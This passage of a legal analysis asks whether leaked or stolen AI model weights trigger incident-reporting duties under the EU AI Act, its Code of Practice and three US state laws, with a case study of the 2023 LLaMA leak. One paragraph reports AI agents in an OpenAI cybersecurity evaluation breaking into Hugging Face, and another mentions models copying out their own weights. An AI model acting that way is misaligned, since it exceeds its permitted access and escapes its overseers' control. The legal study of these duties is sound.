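
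The AI Office might also learn of a harmless theft through a signatory's Model Report. The signatory submits this report before releasing a model, to explain why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined that explanation. The measure lists near misses as an example. A leak could easily qualify, for instance if the developer had relied on API filters to block dangerous requests.

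This route is slower. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then normally five business days to give the AI Office access to it. By then the file could have been circulating for weeks.

### When the model is what someone takes

Measure 9.3 applies when the involvement of a signatory's model leads to a breach. This wording fits a model's attack on a computer network better than it fits the theft of a model, because a stolen model is the target of the breach rather than its cause.

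An attack in July 2026 fits the wording much more easily. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The research organisation METR described the attack in a report the following month. The agents' involvement led directly to a cybersecurity breach, and Measure 9.3 mentions "cyberattacks". According to its technical report, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the measure covered the models in that evaluation, the first report was due by 25 July, whether or not any weights had left their storage.

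Other parts of the Code are also written as if the incident involved something the model did. The final report must contain a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, but a model produces no output when a person copies its weights file from a server.

A developer could use this to argue that the measure covers only breaches that a model carries out, including "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of storage. But the glossary's definition of exfiltration also covers an "unauthorised actor", and those words would have almost no effect in Measure 9.3 if the model had to carry out the breach. The more natural reading is that a model can also be involved in a breach by being stolen. The deadline works on that reading too, because it would run from the day the developer learned that the stolen weights were its own.

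### When the duty to protect the weights ends

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories must protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They must encrypt unreleased weights, restrict access to them, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, or use other measures that achieve the same aims. A developer that sends out weights without recording who holds them may be breaking this commitment, even if the resulting leak is not reportable.

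The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. Guarding such a model closely would achieve little, because a thief could get a better one for free. The commitment also ends once the model's parameters "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

That second limit doesn't specify who has to make the weights public. Read literally, it would end the developer's duty to protect the weights as soon as a working link to a leaked copy appeared on a message board. It would be strange if a failure to protect the weights ended that duty. The context also suggests that the drafters meant a decision by the developer to release the weights, since the alternative, secure deletion, is normally a deliberate act by the developer.

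The dispute has limited practical importance. Once a version is on BitTorrent, better security for the developer's copy of it achieves very little. But the developer will often have other versions, such as a newer one or one without safeguards. When the Code compares models for the purposes of Commitment 6, "model" means a single version, and the limit on the commitment's duration probably works the same way. If so, the leak of one version should leave the duty to protect the others in place.

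A leak could also affect companies that had nothing to do with it. The exemption for weaker models depends on whether a better model is "publicly available for download", and again the text doesn't require the better model's developer to have released it. If a thief published the most capable model in the world, every signatory with a weaker one could claim to be exempt. The Commission would have good reason to resist that claim, particularly if the leaked file was hard to find or needed a data centre to run, but the wording gives the signatories some support.

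Neither limit appears in Commitment 9, so neither cancels the duty to report. If someone steals a model that is exempt from the security rules, its developer must still check whether the theft meets Measure 9.3. The exemption might help the developer indirectly, because without a duty to secure the model, it can more plausibly claim that the weights were not in "secure storage". If a leak ends the security duty for one version, the reporting duty remains, because it arises from the leak itself.

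### Guidance and enforcement

In September 2025 the Commission issued draft guidance on a different duty to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in recruitment, must report these incidents to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) stated that the draft does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. The draft therefore does not directly answer whether stolen weights are reportable, though it concerns the same definition in Article 3(49).

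Under the Omnibus, providers of some high-risk systems, including many built on the provider's own general-purpose model, will send their Article 73 reports of serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This duty is separate from the one on model providers and covers incidents involving systems, not the theft of a model. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

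The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55(1)(c) and says its fields follow the information that the Code requires. Developers that have not signed the Code could also use it. The template helps a developer that has decided to report, but it cannot change the definition of a serious incident.

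The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include requesting information, obtaining access to a model and ordering its recall. The Commission can therefore question a provider about a leak it learns of from the press, even if the provider had no duty to report it. A recall could stop the provider from supplying the model but would not affect the leaked copies.

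## When the leaker was allowed to have the weights

Suppose a developer sends a partner a copy of a model's weights. Under the contract, the partner may run the model on its own server for research but may not pass the file on. One of the partner's employees, whose job includes running the model, posts the file on a public website. Someone who has never dealt with either company downloads it.

The developer sent the copy knowing that the partner's staff would open it, but it did not agree to the posting or the download. The "unauthorized" act, if there was one, was the posting, the download, or the employee's own access. The employee's access would qualify only if breaking the contract can undo a permission that was valid when the developer gave it.

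To isolate that question, this section assumes that the model is large enough for the laws to cover it and that the stranger later uses it to injure someone, which meets the harm condition in the state laws. Those laws require a report of "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, while the EU Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" from secure storage by "an unauthorised actor". There are four plausible ways to apply these words to the example. One reportable act is enough to require a report, so a developer that doesn't want to report must show that none of the acts qualifies.

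### The entry reading: the partner was let in

On the entry reading, access means getting in, and all that matters is whether the person had permission at that moment. The employee had an account on the server and used it to do her job. Posting the file later broke the contract, but it didn't make her earlier access unauthorized. The stranger's access wasn't unauthorized either, because the file was on a public page when he found it.

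The main authority for this view is a criminal case, *Van Buren v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access".

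The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken that law. The majority reasoned that access, in computing, means entering a system or a part of one, such as a folder. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can enter or cannot, and motive makes no difference. Even the prosecution accepted that the relevant clause doesn't cover misusing information after obtaining it. The partner's employee would pass this test easily, because she was allowed to access the weights and posted them only afterwards.

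The Act's history also helps the developer. The 1984 version covered people who had authorized access but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986, and the majority refused to interpret the Act as if it were still there. The three states could have used similar wording to cover the abuse of valid access, but none did.

Some partner leaks would involve unauthorized access even on the entry reading, such as one where the employee used a colleague's password to reach weights in a folder closed to her own account. It is less clear whether access is unauthorized when a contract allows only five named people to open the file and nothing technical stops a sixth. The Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. Orin Kerr, a Berkeley law professor who had urged the Court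 to count only technical barriers, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything". Either answer would give the same result in the example, because the contract there restricts what the employee may do with the file, not whether she may open it.

### The terms reading: access against the licence

On the terms reading, permission to access the weights covers only uses that meet its conditions. The developer let the partner's staff have the weights for research, so the employee had no permission to open the file in order to give it away, even though her password worked.

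Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his *Van Buren* dissent, which two other U.S. Supreme Court justices joined, that permission to use something for one purpose does not cover using it for another. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. A technician may open a celebrity's computer to recover lost files, but not to leak the photographs on it. His closest parallel to a partner leak comes from a standard restatement of American tort law. A landowner lets a neighbour draw water from a spring for the neighbour's own use, but refuses someone else. If the neighbour then enters to fetch water for the person who was refused, he is trespassing, even though he may enter to fetch his own.

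Thomas also thought the gate test gave absurd results for dangerous information. Another clause of the Act covers people who exceed their access to obtain restricted data, including nuclear weapon designs. Under the majority's test, he argued, a scientist who had any legitimate reason to open the designs could obtain them for an unfriendly country without breaking that clause. Anyone who considers frontier weights similarly dangerous will find this objection persuasive.

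The majority replied that principles of property law belong in a statute only if its drafters used the terms of property law. But its reasoning leaves more room for the terms reading under the state laws than the result suggests. The decision turned on the Act's definition of "exceeds authorized access", especially the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The majority conceded that the prosecution and the dissent "might have a point" if they had only the phrase "exceeds authorized access" without its definition. The state laws have no such definition, but their phrase, "unauthorized access", is closer to the Act's other offence, access "without authorization". The majority accepted Van Buren's argument that this other offence is aimed at outside hackers.

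Two of the majority's other reasons apply poorly to the state laws. The Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technical harm to data and computers, which suggested to the majority that Congress was concerned with hacking and not misuse. But the states' weights clause covers death and bodily injury, which result from what someone does with a model after getting it. The majority also worried about criminalizing people who read the news on a work computer, but requiring the developer to file a report doesn't make the partner's employee a criminal.

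Even so, the terms reading is hard to apply when the employee decides to leak the file after she has opened it. Suppose she opened it on Monday for a legitimate experiment, kept a working copy, and decided on Friday to post it. Her access on Monday complied with the contract. Posting the file on Friday was disclosure, and it is a stretch to call that access. The spring example works because the neighbour already had the wrong purpose when he went in.

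The terms reading would also cover events that have little to do with leaks. Suppose the partner has a noncommercial licence but uses the model in a paid health app, and a patient is injured by following the app's advice. The partner's access was unauthorized because it broke the licence, and that access resulted in an injury. The developer would have to report a weights incident even though the weights never left the server. The same could apply when someone downloads an openly released model and breaks a condition of its licence. A clause about the security of weights was probably not meant to create a general duty to report licence violations that end in injury.

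Another difficulty is that the developer usually writes the licence. The majority in *Van Buren* pointed out that one police department might forbid officers to open a database for private purposes, while another might forbid them to use its contents for those purposes. On the prosecution's reading, only a breach of the first rule could lead to a conviction. The Congressional Research Service likewise says this reading would make criminal liability depend on terms of service and other contractual policies. This would be odder still under the state laws, because the company with the duty to report would control when the duty arose. A developer could grant its partners unrestricted access and ban redistribution in a separate clause. A leak would then breach the contract without involving any unauthorized access.

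### The recipient reading: the stranger's access

On the recipient reading, it doesn't matter that the employee was allowed to have the weights, because the stranger got access to them without the developer's authorization.

The federal Act is about access to a computer, whereas the states' clause is about access to "the model weights", and someone can have access to information without entering anybody's system. A student who gets a stolen exam paper from a friend has unauthorized access to the exam, even if he never went near the cabinet where the school kept it.

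Treating the stranger's access as the event also makes it easier to connect the event to the injury, because if that stranger did the harm, nobody else's decision comes between the access and the injury. If the event were the employee's posting, the developer could say that the stranger's own decision caused the injury.

*Van Buren* is also a problem for the recipient reading, because the stranger didn't bypass any access restriction. The developer might add that the employee authorized the download by posting the link. That argument is weaker, because the contract forbade her to share the file, so she couldn't authorize anyone else to download it. But if the contract let the partner share the weights with its own contractors, a contractor who received a copy would have the developer's permission through the partner.

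Under the American federal definition of trade-secret misappropriation in the U.S. Code (2021), a person who acquires a secret is at fault only if he "knows or has reason to know" that it was acquired by improper means. A stranger who downloads a file advertised as a leak would probably meet that test, but one who finds it on a hosting site under an innocent name might not. The states' clause has no such test, but this matters little because the clause imposes no duty or penalty on the stranger.

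The drawback is that a single leak could involve thousands of unauthorized accesses, with more each time somebody copies the file. The harm condition reduces the number considerably, since only access that leads to an injury counts. The New York State Senate's text of the bill that rewrote the state's law also lets a developer amend a report when it learns more about an incident. It is uncertain whether a second injury from the same leak would need a new report. A strict version of the recipient reading would require one if a different stranger had caused the second injury.

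### The transfer reading: the posting as exfiltration

On the transfer reading, the reportable act is the posting. The employee was allowed to open the file but not to send it off the partner's server. Sending it out is exfiltration, which in its usual sense doesn't depend on how the person got access to the data.

The structure of the states' clause supports this. The clause already covers an outside thief's access, so "exfiltration" would add almost nothing if permission to open a file also excused taking it. The word would still cover a model that copied out its own weights, which may be partly what the drafters had in mind. But the most familiar exfiltration by someone with access is a leak by an insider.

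A developer has two serious replies. One is that the weights were no longer in its keeping, because it had given the copy away, the server belonged to the partner, and nobody took anything from the developer. This reply is weaker if the contract confines the file to one named server, requires encryption and obliges the partner to delete the file when the project ends, because the two companies have then agreed on where the developer's weights are to be kept. It is stronger if the developer sent the file to hundreds of people and added only a sentence about redistribution.

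The developer can also point to the drafters' choice of words. The laws separately require developers to secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", a duty that WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) highlights in its summary of the California law. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words. On this argument, if "transfer" covers a partner passing on its copy, "exfiltration" must mean something narrower.

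"Exfiltration" probably does mean something different from "transfer", but the difference needn't exclude posting the weights online. A transfer can go in any direction, including from one of the developer's servers to another that lacks the right protection, while exfiltration is a transfer outwards. An employee who puts weights on a public website has moved them outwards on any reading. The two lists also don't seem to have been drafted to match, because the security duty leaves out "access", which any sensible security plan has to cover.

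Other areas of law treat acquiring information and disclosing it as separate acts. The federal trade-secret definition in the U.S. Code covers disclosure by someone who learned a secret under "a duty to maintain the secrecy" of it, which describes the employee whether or not her access was authorized. Virginia's trade-secrets act, reproduced in course materials from George Mason University (2022), lists using a computer "without authority" separately from breaching a duty of secrecy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to report many data breaches, defines a breach to include "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data".

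These laws make the terms reading look strained, since what the employee did wrong was disclose the file. The developer could also argue from the fact that the states' clause doesn't mention disclosure, although its drafters had examples of laws that did. If any word in the clause covers the employee's act, it is "exfiltration." The GDPR's wording also supports the recipient reading. When a hospital emails a patient's records to the wrong address, the hospital has disclosed them and the person who opens the email has had access to them. That access is still unauthorized even though the GDPR names disclosure separately.

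### How the state laws probably apply

The transfer reading fits the states' clause best because it gives "exfiltration" its own meaning and does not treat every broken licence as a security incident. The recipient reading is a good second argument, mainly because it makes the injury easier to attribute to the event. An agency could use both, calling the posting exfiltration and the download unauthorized access. The entry reading is probably right about the employee's own access, but that access is only one of the acts in the example.

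A partner leak that leads to an injury is therefore more likely than not to be reportable in all three states. A court could disagree, particularly if it relied on *Van Buren* and the contract said little about where the partner had to keep the file. *Van Buren* would not bind a state court here, because it interprets a federal statute.

Published commentary does little to clarify the partner's position. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and a California State Assembly committee analysis both restate the clause almost word for word. No court or agency appears to have ruled on the point.

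Two provisions of the New York bill weaken the case for not reporting the leak. First, the 72-hour period can start once the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer that knew all the facts but misread the word "exfiltration" could not be confident that its mistake had kept the period from starting. Second, nothing in the bill prevents a large developer from arguing that someone else is responsible for the harm, so it can report the leak and still blame the partner or the stranger. This provision also suggests that an event can be a critical safety incident even if an outsider is entirely at fault.

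### How the EU texts probably apply

The EU Act's definition of a serious incident depends on the harm and doesn't mention authorization. If the stranger in the example used the leaked model to seriously injure someone, the provider would have to consider whether the model had directly or indirectly caused that harm, regardless of whether the employee was allowed to have the file. Authorization does matter for the Code's five-day deadline and for leaks that haven't yet hurt anyone.

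Recital 115 of the Act addresses leaks more explicitly than the state laws do. Under its passage on cybersecurity, providers should consider "accidental model leakage", "unauthorised releases" and "unauthorised access or model theft". The employee's posting is an unauthorised release in the ordinary sense of the term.

A developer could also argue that because the recital lists releases and unauthorised access separately, a rule that mentions only unauthorised access might not cover a release. That argument is weak because the items overlap. Most model thefts, for example, involve unauthorised access. The recital also explains the duty to protect a model and doesn't define the incidents that a provider must report. It is better evidence that the EU's legislators knew about leaks by insiders than that they wanted to exclude them from any particular rule.

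In the Code, the dispute is about the words "unauthorised actor". The Code's security appendix gives some support to the entry reading. It calls for developers to explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights through an interface, and to check the list at least every six months. A developer could argue that a person on that list is an authorised actor, whatever she later does with the weights.

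It makes more sense to ask whether the leaker was authorised to do what she did than whether she was on a list of authorised users. The Code's definition of insider threats supports this reading. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it covers hostile operations by people "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and its examples include senior managers and a senior member of the research team, who are the people most likely to be on such a list. If being on the list authorised someone for every purpose, a chief scientist who sold the weights to a rival would not have exfiltrated them. Other parts of the appendix also tie permission to particular acts. One aims to prevent "unauthorised copying" of weights to unmanaged devices, and another allows decryption only "for legitimate use".

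The partner's employee doesn't fit the definition of an insider perfectly. Most of the examples it gives are people inside the developer's own organisation, although the appendix extends background checks to contractors who might obtain access to the weights. "Hostile" may also be the wrong word for someone who posts a file to impress her friends. But the definition includes accidental leakage, and it would be strange to count a careless upload but not a deliberate one. The Code also requires signatories to plan for "other expected threat actors", which could cover a partner's staff even if they are not insiders.

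The recipient reading is weaker under the Code than under the state laws. The stranger is an unauthorised actor, but the Code requires the access or transfer to be from the weights' "secure storage", and he downloaded the file from a public website. He would meet the definition if the employee had given him a password and he had taken the file from the partner's server himself.

So the transfer reading also fits the Code best, provided that the partner's server counts as secure storage. The Code's registry of places that hold unreleased weights can help decide that. If the server is on the registry, the developer has recorded it as a place where its weights are stored, and the posting moved them to a place that isn't on the registry.

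The registry lists devices and locations, not individual copies, so it wouldn't show that the employee had made a second copy on the same server. There may also be no registry, since signatories can use a different method if it achieves the same aim. And if the developer never recorded the partner's server, it could hardly rely on its own omission to show that the copy was outside secure storage.

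The case for treating a partner leak as exfiltration is therefore stronger under the Code than under the state laws. A signatory's duty to report a leak that has harmed nobody is much less certain, because it depends on whether the Act's list of harms limits the Code.

The Commission could settle the meaning of "unauthorised actor" without amending either text. Under the Code's recitals, signatories accept that its safety chapter must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. That guidance would need only a sentence confirming that a person can be authorised to hold weights but not to pass them on.

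## Meta's LLaMA, 2023

Outsiders obtained LLaMA in March 2023 by two routes. Someone whom Meta had apparently approved for access shared a copy over BitTorrent. Within days, a researcher named Shawn Presser found that person's private download link among the shared files and used it to download the weights from Meta's servers. The laws may treat the two routes differently even though both delivered the same files, because the first is a partner leak, if the leaker was approved, and the second is more like using someone else's credentials.

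### The release and its licence

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided each case individually. Even so, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes the company as "publicly releasing" the model, and its research paper, *LLaMA* (2023), calls the models "released openly".

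Applicants filled in an online form. According to Meta's LLaMA setup instructions, approved applicants received an email with a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server checks before it sends a file. They pasted the address into a script called download.sh and ran it. The server apparently didn't check who was using the address.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* restricts redistribution but doesn't ban it entirely. The permission it grants is "personal to you", and the holder cannot transfer or sublicense it. But the holder may "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, provided every copy includes the licence and a copyright notice. A researcher could reasonably have thought this allowed her to send the weights to a collaborator on the same project. Posting them on an anonymous message board would be much harder to defend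 as part of her own research.

The licence bans commercial, military and surveillance uses, and it ends automatically if the holder breaks any of its terms. It sets no rules on where the holder must keep the weights, whether to encrypt them or when to delete them.

### How the files got out

CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on 4chan on Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and attributes it to a user called "llamanon" in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. Time zones don't explain the difference, since Thursday evening in India was still Thursday in the United States, but the legal analysis is the same for either date.

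Somebody then proposed a change to the files in Meta's LLaMA project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The proposal, called a pull request, asked Meta to add the torrent link to save bandwidth. Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the request had been there for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt.

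Presser, an independent researcher who uses the name shawwn on GitHub, was downloading the torrent. He gave his account in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript. The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link, which he said Meta had sent to the leaker. The leaker had presumably pasted the link into download.sh, following Meta's setup instructions, and then shared the whole folder.

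With that link, Presser could download from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. The full set of files was about 235 gigabytes, so the download would have taken about 18 minutes. He published a script on GitHub, called llama-dl, that let anyone do the same.

Meta shut off the link within about two hours, over the weekend of 4–5 March. Presser put the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time in an early version of his *llama-dl* notes. By 3:58 a.m. he had copied everything to storage he controlled at the internet company Cloudflare, which did not charge for downloads, and had changed the script to use that copy. He assumed thousands of people then downloaded the weights from him.

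Meta has not publicly confirmed Presser's account of the link, but it fits the way Meta distributed the files. In later notes, Presser conceded that it "may be illegal to knowingly use a private download link" meant for someone else, but he thought Meta was unlikely to pursue people over a model it advertised as open source.

### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

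Meta also tried to get copies removed. Vice reported a takedown request in the week after the leak and attributed the notice about it to GitHub. The wording is nearly identical to a notice that osanseviero, a Hugging Face employee, posted on Hugging Face's site in *Legal issue(s)*, so the request probably went to Hugging Face.

On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta then complained to GitHub about Presser's llama-dl. In the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the contractor asserted that nobody could distribute LLaMA without Meta's "express written permission". GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, made up of Presser's original and other users' copies of it. This removed his script from GitHub, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

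On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), who led the U.S. Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used and what it had done since to limit the damage. An incident report to a regulator would include some of the same information.

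The senators wanted answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, though he told staff that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". Meta does not appear to have published a reply, and the number of people it approved for access is still not public.

### What is known about the leaker

The leaked files were genuine. Presser's BitTorrent program accepted his downloaded copy as complete and immediately began sharing it, which it would do only if his files matched those in the torrent. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that another researcher had found that the leaked files matched Meta's official version.

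The leaker's status is less certain. Presser inferred that the person was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee, because Meta sent download links to applicants and one of those links was in the torrent. This is the most likely explanation, but an approved researcher could have forwarded the link to a friend who leaked the files. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

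Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process could mean that someone applied under false pretences, which may not have been difficult. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments that Meta had granted access without much questioning, and a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office described the vetting as apparently minimal. An applicant whom Meta barely checked still had its permission, but none of the reporting laws explains whether permission obtained by lying about one's identity counts as authorization.

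Analytics India Magazine also claimed, without giving a source, that Meta had put a "unique identifier code" in the model to catch leakers and that the leaker had left it there. The claim may be a garbled account of the download link, which was unique to one recipient and was in the torrent but not in the weights.

Presser's comparison can't rule out a hidden mark in the weights, because he used the leaker's link and would have received the same marked files. The Verge's researcher provides better evidence, because if his official copy came through a different link, an exact match would mean the weights carried no mark specific to the leaker. With or without a mark, Meta could probably have identified the recipient by checking the leaked link against its records, as Presser pointed out. Meta has not publicly named anyone.

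### LLaMA's size against today's thresholds

Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. LLaMA is a dense model, so the usual estimate applies:

6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

| Threshold | Training compute | LLaMA-65B in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in the three state laws | 10²⁶ | About 1/183 of the threshold |
| Presumed systemic risk in the EU Act | 10²⁵ | About 1/18 of the threshold |
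| Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | About 5.5 times the threshold |

No reasonable error in the estimate would change these results. Even the four LLaMA models together come to less than 10²⁴ operations.

The leak as it happened would therefore fail the coverage test in all three states. California and Illinois invite frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it. In the EU, LLaMA-65B would probably count as a general-purpose model, while the smallest version, trained with about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, would fall below the Commission's rule of thumb. Meta would have to report serious incidents involving either model only if the Commission designated that model as posing systemic risk, which is hard to imagine for one so far behind current models.

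Meta might also have argued that it never put LLaMA on the EU market, because only approved researchers received it. But the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. That description would help the Commission show that Meta had a business reason for giving out free copies.

### Whether anyone was hurt

None of the 2023 accounts of the leak describes a death or injury traced to it. The senators, who had every reason to mention one, instead cited two other problems. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from LLaMA, partly because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Alpaca may have had no connection to the leak, since Meta approved researchers like those at Stanford to use LLaMA.

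In the letter's more serious examples, LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. It would also produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but its maker said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

The Verge cited researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who observed that no malicious use of language models had been documented at the time. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was reproducing LLaMA's training data for an open model, told VentureBeat that there was "little to zero supporting evidence of societal harms" from AI. He had a commercial interest in that view, but the senators' examples don't contradict it.

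These accounts end in June 2023, three months after the leak. Someone could have been hurt later, or defrauded with the model's help without anyone connecting the fraud to LLaMA. No injury appears in the early record, and on that record Meta would have had no known injury to report.

The EU's list of harms is longer, but no recorded harm from the leak clearly fits it. LLaMA's training text included scraped web pages, but nobody appears to have shown that the leak breached data-protection law. Meta alleged copyright infringement, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. But by that reasoning every pirated film would breach a fundamental right, and the list of serious incidents was probably not meant to cover such cases.

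LLaMA's small size also helped it spread. Analytics India Magazine reported that within days people had a version running on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card. A leaked model above the state threshold would probably reach fewer users.

### A larger LLaMA under the state laws

On the recorded facts, Meta wouldn't have had to report the leak even if LLaMA had used more than 10²⁶ operations and the three state laws had applied in March 2023. The weights clause requires a death or bodily injury. If there had been an injury, the duty to report would have depended on whether either route involved "unauthorized access" to the weights or their "exfiltration". For the torrent, the answer differs across the four readings.

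On the entry reading, under which only permission to get in matters, the torrent was not a listed event. The leaker had Meta's approval and used the link Meta had sent. The people who downloaded the torrent got the file from other users and never entered a system closed to them. This changes if an approved researcher had forwarded the email to the leaker, who would then have had no permission to use the link.

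The terms reading, which limits permission to uses that follow the licence, probably makes the torrent a listed event. If the leaker downloaded the weights in order to share them, the access broke the licence from the start. If the leaker decided to share them later, posting the file on 4chan broke the licence and ended it under the automatic termination clause. A new torrent works only if someone with the complete file keeps sending out pieces until others have them all, so the leaker's computer had to keep reading the weights after the licence had ended. A judge might find this argument too clever, but it applies even if the leaker's original access was lawful.

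The leak is most clearly reportable under the recipient reading, because the strangers who downloaded the torrent had never applied to Meta for access. Meta's best reply would be that its distribution clause might have authorized a colleague to receive a copy for the licence holder's research. That would hardly cover every anonymous reader of a message board.

The transfer reading, under which posting the file is exfiltration, generally fits the state laws best, but it fits these facts poorly. Exfiltration means taking weights out of the place where they are kept, and Meta hadn't specified one. An approved researcher could store the file on any computer and make copies for research. Meta could say that the weights left its custody when the researcher finished downloading them. A regulator could answer that Meta had entrusted the weights to a particular person and that posting them took them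 out of that person's custody. But the licence gives little support for treating the person's computer as secure storage.

If someone had been injured, Meta would probably have had to report the torrent, mainly because strangers had obtained the weights. Meta's loose terms would have made this duty less certain.

Presser's download is easier to classify because he took the file from Meta's own server, which even the entry reading probably covers. The code in the link was there to restrict downloads to people Meta had approved, and he knew Meta had issued this one to someone else, though he didn't guess a password or defeat any security. Meta could object that the server would accept the link from anyone who had it, and that by then anyone could find the link in the torrent, but using it was still closer to borrowing a colleague's password than to opening a public web page.

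The other three readings raise little doubt. Presser had no approval from Meta, so he could not have been acting within the terms of a permission. He was also an unauthorized recipient. Copying the files moved them from Meta's storage to his, so Meta could not argue that they had already left its possession.

Showing that an injury resulted from Presser's download would have been much harder. He was already getting the same files from the torrent and would have had them within a day. The people who used his link or mirror could have used the torrent too. If one of them had later used LLaMA to hurt someone, Meta could have argued that the injury would have happened anyway. The copies were identical, so nobody could tell from a file where it had come from.

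Which event supplied the copy that did the harm would matter less to a regulator than to a court deciding who should pay for the injury. The law requires a report if either event qualifies, and Meta would have known about both. It could have described them in a single report without deciding which was the source.

### The same facts under the EU Act and the Code

The four readings make no difference under the Act alone, because it defines a serious incident only by harm. No listed harm is on record, so Meta would have had nothing to report about either route.

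Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, so the Code's five-day deadline for reporting exfiltration would not bind it. If Meta had signed, the Code would have distinguished the two routes more sharply than the state laws do, because it requires that the weights come from "secure storage."

The torrent fits the Code's definition of exfiltration badly. On the entry reading, an approved researcher is not an unauthorised actor. On the terms reading, the leaker might have been one, but whether the definition fits depends on when they decided to share the weights. If they had decided before downloading them, the download was unauthorised access to Meta's own storage. If they decided later, the weights were already on the leaker's computer, which was not secure storage even if the licence had lapsed. The recipient reading also fails, because the downloaders took the file from each other.

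On the transfer reading, the result again depends on whether the leaker's computer was secure storage. In its licence, Meta didn't ask researchers where they kept the weights, but that would be a poor excuse for a signatory. Meta could also argue that the rules on unreleased weights didn't apply, since its own announcement called LLaMA "released". That argument would be weak because people had to apply to use the model.

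Presser's download fits much better, because he was not on any list of approved users and the weights were on a server Meta controlled. Meta could hardly use the server's weak checks to argue that it wasn't secure storage.

Meta might also have argued that its duty to protect the weights had ended, and that its server no longer had to be secure storage, because the torrent had already made LLaMA available for public download when Presser used the link. But Meta would still have had a duty to report, and it evidently still wanted to keep people out, because it closed the link within hours of learning that others were using it.

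If the five-day deadline applied, the five days would have started no later than 5 March, when Meta shut off the link, and a first report would have been due by 10 March. The leak caused no known harm, so Meta could have argued from the Act's list of harms that no report was due, but whether a harmless theft must be reported is disputed.

The Code would therefore have applied most clearly to Presser's link, the less important of the two events. The link worked for about two hours after he publicised it and gave people files that were already on BitTorrent. The torrent made LLaMA public, but it is much harder to classify as exfiltration under the Code.

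The table shows whether each route would have counted as a listed event if the model had been large enough and, for the Code, if Meta had signed it. The last row gives the result based on the recorded harm.

| Reading | State laws: torrent | State laws: Meta's server | EU Act alone: either route | Code: torrent | Code: Meta's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No | Probably | No listed harm | No | Probably |
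| Terms | Probably | Yes | No listed harm | Doubtful | Yes |
| Recipient | Yes | Yes | No listed harm | No | Yes |
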